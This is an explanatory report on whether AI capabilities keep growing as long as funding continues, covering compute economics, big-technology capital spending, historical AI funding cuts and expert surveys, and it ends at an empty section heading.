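# Does AI keep advancing as long as it is funded? Money, AI progress and the effects on society

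## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that AI systems will keep getting more capable for as long as someone pays for the research. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, so it matters whether the assumption is true and what exactly it means. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a careful version of it in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organizations. They expect "sustained investment" in research and training to keep making AI more capable until 2030, but say it remains very uncertain which new abilities will appear.

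The claim has three steps: money pays for computing power and researchers, these produce more capable systems, and the systems change society. Any one step can fail even if the others work. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of what the big technology companies invest, attributes the cut to outside suppliers who delivered capacity late, so Microsoft had the money but could not get the machines in time. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew a large model called GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as expected from the computing power behind it. Bengio and colleagues read this as a hint that more computing power does not always bring a matching economic return. A diagnostic system that equals doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years before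 hospitals use it widely.

### How developers build and measure a model

The claim is about general-purpose AI models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text, produce computer code or analyze images. During training, a computer shows the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever it gets something wrong. The first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to math problems.

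Running a finished model, called inference, also takes computing power each time someone asks it a question. Developers have found that a model often does better on hard problems if it works through intermediate steps before answering, so using more computing power at this stage can now make a model more capable too.

Compute is the amount of calculation available for all this. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros.

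Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers produce a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable one with less. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of about a threefold gain a year, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. A developer's effective compute is its compute multiplied by this gain.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores tend to overstate how well models do real work, partly because some models were trained on the questions and partly because test problems are tidier than real ones. A newer measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. On software tasks, the time horizon rose from a few seconds in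 2019 to about two and a half hours in 2025, and it has risen considerably since. The 2025 figure falls to between 20 and 30 minutes if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

### What "as long as it is funded" can mean

"Sustained" funding can be level, with the same amount spent on AI each year, or growing, with spending rising by a similar factor each year, as it has in recent years. Everyday usage suggests level funding, but forecasters mostly mean growing funding. Bengio and colleagues treat a fivefold annual increase in the compute used to train the largest models as a driver of recent advances, and they expect that increase to slow substantially if investment does not continue. Level funding could not support such rapid growth in compute for long. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a forecast by a research group that tracks AI trends, projects that the computer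 clusters for training leading models will cost over $100 billion by 2030 if present trends hold. Google DeepMind, itself an AI developer, commissioned the forecast.

The claim could also mean either that funding is necessary, so progress stops when the money does, or that it is sufficient, so progress continues as long as the money does. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that a single training run for a leading model costs about $500 million in compute. That is evidence that funding is necessary, but little evidence that it is sufficient, since people can spend heavily on something that has stopped working.

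Funding is necessary for AI progress only in a loose sense. If investment falls, Bengio and colleagues expect capability gains to depend more on algorithmic progress, which would be slower but would not stop. Catching up with the best models also costs little. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation spreads the best existing abilities without adding to them, and someone still has to pay for the stronger model.

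Funding is sufficient for progress only if developers can buy as many chips and as much electricity and usable data as they want, and extra compute keeps producing better models. The record on compute is encouraging. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that describe how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow, and the pattern has held over a millionfold range of model sizes. But these laws are only observed patterns, and they may break down at scales nobody has tried.

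Then there is the question of pace. "AI will keep advancing" is true if models get slightly better each year, and it is also true if they improve faster than ever. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up four scenarios for 2030, which Bengio and colleagues set out with a historical parallel for each:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, when it levelled off at around 500 knots.
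- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had used up the easy finds of the 1940s to 1960s.
- Progress continues at a rapid rate, as it did for decades in computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years.
- Progress accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020 when new techniques arrived.

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible, based on evidence from before December 2025. Someone who says AI will keep improving and someone who says its rapid rise is ending may not disagree, because both could be describing the antibiotics scenario.

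The strength of the claim depends heavily on these distinctions. It is a mild prediction that growing funding will bring some further advance over the next few years, but a bold one that level funding is enough to keep up the present pace, as a little arithmetic shows.

### Five years of level and growing budgets

Suppose a developer rents $1 billion worth of compute this year, and price-performance, the amount of compute one dollar buys, grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. After n years, a budget that stays at $1 billion a year buys 1.4<sup>n</sup> times as much compute as this year's. A budget that triples every year buys (3 × 1.4)<sup>n</sup>, or 4.2<sup>n</sup>, times as much. Some companies' compute budgets are growing at close to that rate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year and that of its rival Anthropic about fourfold.

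| Years from now | Level budget | Compute it buys | Growing budget | Compute it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 1.4 | $3 billion | 4.2 |
| 2 | $1 billion | 2.0 | $9 billion | 18 |
| 3 | $1 billion | 2.7 | $27 billion | 74 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 3.8 | $81 billion | 311 |
| 5 | $1 billion | 5.4 | $243 billion | 1,307 |

After five years, the developer on a level budget has more than five times the compute it started with, only because chips have become better value. The developer with the growing budget reaches that point in about fourteen months, and after five years it has 243 times as much compute as the other.

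If methods improve threefold a year under both budgets, the level budget's effective compute grows 4.2 times a year, exactly as fast as the growing budget's raw compute in the table. After five years it is about 1,300 times higher, so on these numbers level funding still allows a great deal of progress. But methods may not improve equally fast under both budgets. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a developer whose budget has stopped growing can run fewer new experiments than one whose budget triples each year. If algorithmic progress depends heavily on a growing supply of such experiments, level funding slows algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Much of the disagreement about AI's future is about how strong that dependence is.

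The budget's growth has to slow at some point, probably well within five years, whatever anyone believes about the technology. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. Tripling that five times would bring it to about $9.7 trillion a year. By comparison, JPMorgan expects the whole world to spend $900 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026).

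### Who pays

Companies pay for most of it, and a handful of them pay for a very large share. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, in this case mainly chips, data centers and power supply. The four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. Some of this is not for AI, and much of the AI spending will serve customers instead of research. Adding the compute bills of developers such as Anthropic would count some money twice, because a developer that rents capacity is often paying for machines already included in a cloud company's capital expenditure.

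Until recently, these companies could cover the cost from what their businesses earned. But in the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital spending of $556.9 billion and cash from operations of $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported by Financial Express. It was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending exceeded their cash from operations.

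Lenders make up part of the difference. Over those nine months, the same five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which have a fairly low risk of default, according to the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026). Shareholders also contribute. The five companies cut share buybacks, a common way of returning cash to investors, by 83% to $13.6 billion, and Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion by selling new stock.

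Public research budgets are tiny by comparison. NITRD (2026), the US program that coordinates federal research on computing, puts the government's request for AI research and development in fiscal 2026 at just over $2.8 billion. Its estimate for fiscal 2025 is about $4.2 billion, including AI work within programs that have another main purpose. At their third-quarter rate, the four big companies spend that much in less than two days. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts roughly $20.4 billion of US public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same twelve years.

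CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* argues that the small public share of funding matters more than its size suggests, because it pays for early ideas that companies later build on and for work, such as research on security and privacy, that earns no single firm much in the short run. CSIS, a Washington think tank, is advocating for more spending by Congress, but the division of labor it describes is real. Total AI spending can therefore rise steeply while the part that pays for long-range ideas shrinks. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science from existing agencies' budgets, while its science adviser told Congress that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027.

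Governments may come to spend much more on AI, though more on buying machines than on funding research. The US administration's defense request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about eleven times the federal AI research total for 2025. Congress had not approved the request by November 2026. The American split between public and private money also can't be assumed to hold in China, where Stanford HAI estimates that state-backed investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

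### The main positions

Some forecasters hold that AI progress follows spending. Epoch AI reviews the usual reasons for expecting a slowdown by 2030, including shortages of data and electricity. It finds most of them surmountable and concludes that present trends are the best baseline.

Others expect the spending to stop producing advances, either because today's training methods will plateau or because energy and good data will become too scarce.

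Others think AI will speed up its own development. Developers already use it to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. If it can take over much more of the research, a given budget will buy more progress each year, and the size of the budget will matter less.

Some people doubt that the money will last. Companies could cut back sharply if revenue disappoints, and investors are already uneasy. Amazon's shares fell in October 2026 after it reported burning through $42.4 billion in twelve months, and its chief executive still told analysts to expect "meaningfully more" capital spending in 2027, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). An investor who sells on that news can agree with Epoch AI that progress follows spending and disagree only about whether the spending will continue.

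## What funding cuts and surges did to AI research in the past

AI has lost its funding before, in periods researchers call AI winters. The name caught on after a 1984 conference at which Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, who remembered an earlier round of cuts, warned that enthusiasm for AI had got out of hand. The winters and the surges of money between them are the closest thing to an experiment on how funding affects AI progress. They are limited evidence, because there are only a few cases and funders usually cut work that already seemed to be going badly.

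### Machine translation after 1966

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Its promoters suggested that practical translation might be three to five years away. American agencies wanted to read Soviet science, and they spent about $20 million on machine translation over the next decade or so.

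In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed a committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding machine translation research. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". When the Georgetown team tried to produce usable output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the results by hand, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. The committee also found no shortage of human translators, so the agencies had little need for machine translation even if it worked. It recommended paying for basic research on language and for tools to help translators.

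American funding for machine translation then largely stopped for more than a decade. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the sponsoring agencies had become increasingly pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had already reduced their spending. That puts the start of the decline in about 1962 or 1963, before the committee existed, which does not fit well with the common account that the report killed the field. Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, also re-examined the report's wording because he thought many people had forgotten or misunderstood it.

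Researchers in Canada, France and the Soviet Union carried on, which provides a rough control group. From the late 1970s, a Canadian system successfully translated weather bulletins, a very narrow kind of text, but nobody produced good general translation. The advance came around 1990, when IBM researchers trained statistical models on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. That approach needed large amounts of digital text and much faster computers, which no translation project could have bought in 1966. The cut probably prevented some useful groundwork in the United States, but it is hard to argue that it delayed good translation by much.

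### British AI after the Lighthill report

Britain's cut also followed a review. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a famous specialist in fluid dynamics, to help him decide which to support.

Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three parts. He saw value in practical automation and in computer models of the brain, but not in the work that was supposed to connect them, especially general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. When a program plans by searching through possible actions, the number of sequences it has to consider multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, it has to check 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and 10<sup>20</sup> to look twenty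 steps ahead. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only three steps further ahead in the same time. If Lighthill was right, more money for the same methods would have produced almost no progress.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed with Lighthill. He pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and listed many authors without referring to any specific papers. But McCarthy also accepted that AI research had serious deficiencies.

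The Council concentrated its support on a few universities. There is no exact figure for the cut because it fell on separate grants rather than on a program with its own budget. Edinburgh suffered most. Its researchers had built one of the most advanced robots of the time, which could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, and much of that work ended. Large sums returned only in 1983 with the Alvey program, worth about £350 million from government and industry over five years. Britain set up the program largely in response to Japan.

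Of the cuts described here, this one is the most likely to have done real damage, because a leading group broke up and some of its people left. But the damage was mostly to Britain. American groups with more money ran into the same search problem in the 1970s and did not produce general-purpose robots either.

### The expert-systems bust

In the late 1980s, customers were the first to withdraw. An expert system is a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation began using one called XCON in 1980 to check that customers' computer orders were complete, and eventually estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies wanted expert systems too. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describes the industry growing from a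 few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Some of this money was spent on Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language most AI researchers used. That market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. One of the main manufacturers went bankrupt that year, and the largest, Symbolics, went bankrupt in 1993.

Expert systems did not learn, so someone had to rewrite their rules whenever products or regulations changed, and a system could fail badly on a case its developers had not foreseen. Buyers found that many systems cost more to maintain than they were worth. In this case, progress clearly stalled before funding fell. The hardware makers, by contrast, failed because general-purpose computers were improving so fast that nobody needed specialized ones.

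### Two large programs that missed their aims

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers that would hold conversations, translate languages and reason about what they were told. It cost about ¥54 billion ($400 million). The engineers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the consequences. They planned to make this powerful by building machines that carried out many deductions at once.

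The project did build its machines, the last of which linked hundreds of processors and could perform more than 100 million deductions a second. Faster deduction did not lead to conversation or good translation. A translation program needs an enormous amount of knowledge about words and the world, and the project had no practical way to supply it. Meanwhile, commercial processors were catching up with the special hardware. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

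The United States responded to Japan with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. In 1985 the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at walking pace. It later improved, but DARPA gave up on it before the end of the decade.

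Some of the money had effects much later. It helped pay for parallel computers and for robot vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers trained a small neural network to steer in the late 1980s. In 1995 a minivan from the same university steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the country, while people worked the pedals. An evaluation of the funding in 1993 would have missed this result, and in 1995 commercial robot taxis were still decades away.

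Both programs are evidence that money is not sufficient for progress, but that evidence applies less strongly to today's spending, partly because the sums are now much larger. By Fitzgerald's count, four technology companies invested as much in a little over a day in the third quarter of 2026 as the Strategic Computing Initiative spent in total, adjusted for inflation. The planners of the 1980s also had to commit to a method years before they could find out whether it worked. A developer today can test a method on small models and use scaling laws to estimate how much a bigger one would improve, which doesn't remove the risk but makes a decade-long mistake less likely.

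### Neural networks on small budgets

Today's AI is based on neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Research on them was short of money for much of its history. The US Navy funded an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn some elementary patterns, and support faded. Support recovered in the late 1980s, after researchers popularized an efficient way to train networks with several layers, then faded again as other methods did better on the small datasets of the time.

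In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a program on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. By most accounts the program cost less than a million dollars a year. Much of its value came from regular meetings among a small group of researchers who believed in the approach, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, when few others took it seriously.

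The research succeeded in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a contest in which programs had to recognize what was in a photograph. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among a program's first five guesses. Their network got 15.3% of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network on 1.2 million labeled photos in less than a week, using two graphics cards that cost around $500 each. Most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s.

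A rough calculation suggests that more money could not have brought that result forward by decades. Training the network took something like 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, cost about $8 million and could do at most 160 million operations a second, so one machine would have needed about a century. Finishing in six days would have taken some 6,000 machines, costing nearly $50 billion, which was more than the US government spent on all research and development that year. Even with those machines, there would have been no large collection of digital photos to train on.

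People who bought video games paid for the graphics chips behind the 2012 result, and people who put their pictures online supplied most of the photos. CIFAR funded neither, so a history that counts only AI research grants leaves out most of the spending that made the result possible. The CIFAR story also has a selection problem, because people rarely tell similar stories about small programs that kept an unpopular idea alive without success.

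*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) compares measures of AI research output with a very simple economic model that treats Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, as the main driver of progress. The model has no free parameters, meaning that it was not tuned to match the AI data. The paper warns that AI cannot make up for slower chip improvement forever by taking a growing share of the world's computing power, because that share cannot exceed 100%. It also calls for better estimates of how much computing power goes into AI research. Without them, it is difficult to separate the effect of cheaper chips from that of everything else that was growing at the same time.

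### Did the cuts cause the stagnation?

Disappointing results seem mostly to have led to funding cuts, rather than the reverse. Machine translation and expert systems had disappointed their funders before the cuts came, and Lighthill described a problem that better-funded researchers abroad had not solved.

Funders sometimes stopped paying for research even after it met its goals. Between 1971 and 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on systems to understand speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met the target, but DARPA declined to pay for a successor. Speech research survived because IBM and others kept working on it, and the statistical methods they developed came to dominate the field. This case suggests that a funding cut does less harm when someone else is willing to pay for the work.

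Slow progress and funding cuts can also cause each other. Funders withdraw after disappointing results, trained people leave, and fewer researchers remain to fix what went wrong. Neural networks are the most likely example. More people working on them in the 1990s would have been useful, even if the hardware was not ready.

Computers kept getting cheaper during every past AI winter because businesses and households were buying them for other purposes. Researchers who came back to a problem after ten years of scarce funding had far better machines. A future funding cut might also slow progress in hardware, since AI developers and the cloud companies that serve them now pay for much of the most advanced chip production.

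### What researchers think half the money would have done

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. Some of the questions were about how sensitive AI progress was to its inputs, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the answers.

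For the funding question, respondents imagined that the field had received "half as much funding (in both academic and industry labs)" during the previous ten years and estimated, as a percentage, how much less progress they would expect to have seen. Each respondent answered three of five such questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the questions and drew 738 responses, or 17% of those contacted.

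| Change imagined over the past decade | Less progress, 2016 (median) | Answers in 2016 | Less progress, 2022 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 | 50% |

The typical respondent thought that money mattered a great deal, but that half the funding would still have produced 60 to 65% of the progress. The rows are not fully comparable, because by the end of the imagined decade a dollar buys a quarter as much computing as it really did, while the funding question never cuts the budget by more than half. The inputs also overlap, since a lab with half the money would hire fewer people and buy fewer computers.

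Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked again in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a much larger survey with 2,778 responses from about 18,500 working email addresses. Respondents again gave the most weight to falling computing costs. They gave the least to researcher effort and to algorithms, although algorithms had tied for first place in 2016. Grace and colleagues thought the answers were even enough across the inputs to count against the common view, roughly formalized in the Moore's Law model, that cheap computing is the dominant driver. But so many answers were 0% or 100% that they suspected some people had misunderstood the question. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) repeats that caution and gives the results in an appendix.

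Even respondents who understood the question were estimating the effect of halved budgets, rather than level funding. If budgets were growing, halving every year's budget leaves them growing just as fast from a lower base. Suppose for simplicity that the quality of AI in any year depended only on that year's spending. Halving the budgets would then delay the field by the time budgets take to double. Losing 40% of a decade's progress amounts to a delay of about four years, which would fit budgets that double every four years. For a company whose spending triples every year, as OpenAI's compute spending roughly does, the delay would be less than eight months. The survey answers describe a period when spending grew much more slowly, so they can't simply be applied to the present.

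The respondents' judgement is also open to doubt, because small changes in wording greatly changed their other answers. In 2023, for example, they expected machines to be able to do every task about 70 years before machines could do every job. People who work in industry, where most of the money now is, were also less likely to respond.

The record of expert forecasts is mixed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that a group of forecasters had been about right on benchmarks for 2025, though too low on revenue. Forecasts like these can at least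 be checked eventually, but no one can check answers to the funding question, because no one will ever observe a decade of AI research on half the money.

They do agree with another survey that asked the reverse question. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked experts how much faster AI research would go with unlimited computing power. Just over half (51.2%) thought the pace would at least double. The rest did not expect it to double, presumably because they thought something else would hold the research back.

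## From spending to working computing power

AI developers spend more on computing power than on anything else. Epoch AI estimates that compute made up about 70% of Anthropic's costs in 2025. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, it made up 62% and 57% of costs over parts of that year.

Compute's share of Anthropic's costs has since fallen, although the compute bill keeps growing. The company's costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $17.5 billion, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). About $10 billion of that, or 57%, went to compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

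### Where the 57 cents go

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes on developing models rather than running them for customers. Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. If the split was similar in the third quarter, those three uses took about 38 cents of each dollar the company spent that quarter.

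The final training run, which produces the model customers see, uses only a small part of that. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about 12% of MiniMax's research compute, excluding a family of video models, and a similar share of OpenAI's. If Anthropic is similar, its final runs cost less than five cents of each dollar, and much of the rest pays for experiments. A developer whose budget stopped growing could therefore still train bigger models for a while by running fewer experiments, though its methods would probably improve more slowly.

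OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that those four companies and Meta owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Renting computing power often requires a long commitment. OpenAI mostly signs long-term contracts and keeps the same chips for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic's commitments and planned investments total $895 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, and Digitec reports that a large part of the total is for compute contracts Anthropic cannot cancel. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Developers that need chips sooner have to pay extra. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented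 $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts at significantly higher prices, which it named as a main reason for its operating loss.

The cloud company, in turn, has to pay for buildings and machines long before it collects rent on them. Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate.

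### How much compute a dollar buys

Researchers often count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by dividing the number of simple operations each can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. These are theoretical speeds, and real performance can differ.

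The same researchers' price estimates, in a dataset on Epoch AI's site, illustrate how compute gets cheaper. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, cost about $12,000 and had a little under a third of the H100's capacity, which works out at $38,000 per H100-equivalent. The H100 cost about $25,000. Google's own v6e chip cost about $4,400 per H100-equivalent in late 2024. Google's figure is lower partly because it is what the company pays its suppliers, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit.

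For whole systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year, while their hardware costs grew 1.9 times a year. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3 times a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses about the same figure. This makes the factor of 1.4 in the earlier five-year example slightly high. At 1.3, a constant budget buys 3.7 times as much compute after five years instead of 5.4 times.

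But counting raw operations misses some improvements. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A developer that rents chips may see none of these gains during a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that better chips and software kept making compute cheaper, but usage rose faster than costs fell, so total spending went up and even record investment did not meet demand.

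### How fast compute has grown

Most of the public figures on the growth of compute come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts, chip shipments and, in its *AI data centers*, satellite images and building permits. Most of its estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and a mistake in one of its datasets can carry over into others.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period | Estimate |
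|---|---|---|---|
| World AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 2022 to 2025 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| New capacity added each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Largest single data center, by compute | 3.3× | August 2024 to May 2026 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Largest single data center, by power | 2.3× | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
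| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | recent years | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2023 to third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Compute used to train leading models | 4–5× | up to early 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |

The last row matters most for capability but has the weakest evidence, because there is little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025.

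World capacity and new capacity grow at different rates because world capacity counts every chip in the world, while new capacity counts only the latest deliveries. Deliveries were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, so the current rate of about 2.5 times a year is a marked slowdown. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between two generations of Nvidia chips. Since recent purchases make up most of the world's stock, growth in world capacity will also slow to about 2.5 times a year if deliveries keep growing at that rate.

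Higher spending accounts for most of this growth. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. Multiplying that factor of 1.7 by the 1.3 or 1.4 for price-performance gives 2.2 to 2.4, close to the 2.5 that chip sales imply. The spending has been easy to predict so far. Epoch AI forecast $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If the trend continues, they will spend about $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

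Individual AI data centers are also getting larger. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest in September 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. Musk's next site, Colossus 2, had overtaken it by November.

### What level spending would do

If the world's yearly spending on AI chips stayed at today's level, the stock of chips would still grow quickly for a while, because owners would add much more each year than they retired.

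The table below assumes that new capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 a year until spending levelled off, that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that chips last five years. New and total capacity each start at 1.

| Years after spending levels off | New capacity bought that year | Total capacity | Growth of the total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5× |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.8× |
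| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.6× |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.5× |
| 4 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 1.5× |
| 5 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 1.4× |

If spending stays level for five years, the world ends up with about nine times as much AI compute as it started with. If new capacity instead kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would end up with almost a hundred times as much. Under level spending, growth in total capacity slows every year until it matches the yearly gain in price-performance, and then stays there. People disagree about how long AI chips last. If they last three years, growth falls to a factor of 1.4 a year by the third year. If they last five years and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, total capacity grows about sevenfold over the five years.

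A 2025 calculation applies similar reasoning to the largest training systems. It compares the roughly 24,000 A100s on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips that OpenAI was due to use in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. That is about a 160-fold increase in computing power over four years, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of such systems was also rising, by a factor of about 2.35 a year. At that rate, a system built in 2028 would cost $140 billion and one built in 2030 would cost $770 billion, which is hard to imagine anyone paying unless AI has become enormously profitable by then. Once spending stops growing, computing power increases only through better price-performance, and its annual growth factor falls from 3.55 to 1.4. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until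 about 2050.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated the Abilene site's computing power at 510,000 H100-equivalents and expected it to reach 1 million in November, which is about what the first half of this calculation assumed.

The second half is much less certain, because small changes in the yearly factor compound over decades and shift the final date by many years. If the yearly factor is 1.3 instead of 1.4, the second factor of 2,000 arrives in about 2057. If spending rises by 10% a year instead of staying level, it arrives around 2046.

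Price-performance may also depend on spending, since chipmakers pay for research out of their sales. A plateau in spending would help buyers in one way, because chipmakers competing for fewer new orders would have to lower their prices and accept smaller profits. But that gain would come only once, and even a 60% fall in the price of a complete system would be worth less than three years of ordinary progress at 1.4 times a year.

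Developers can also put more compute into a model without a faster training system by training for longer, or they can shift chips from experiments and customer service to a big training run. The compute in the largest models could therefore grow considerably faster than 1.4 times a year for a few years after spending levels off.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

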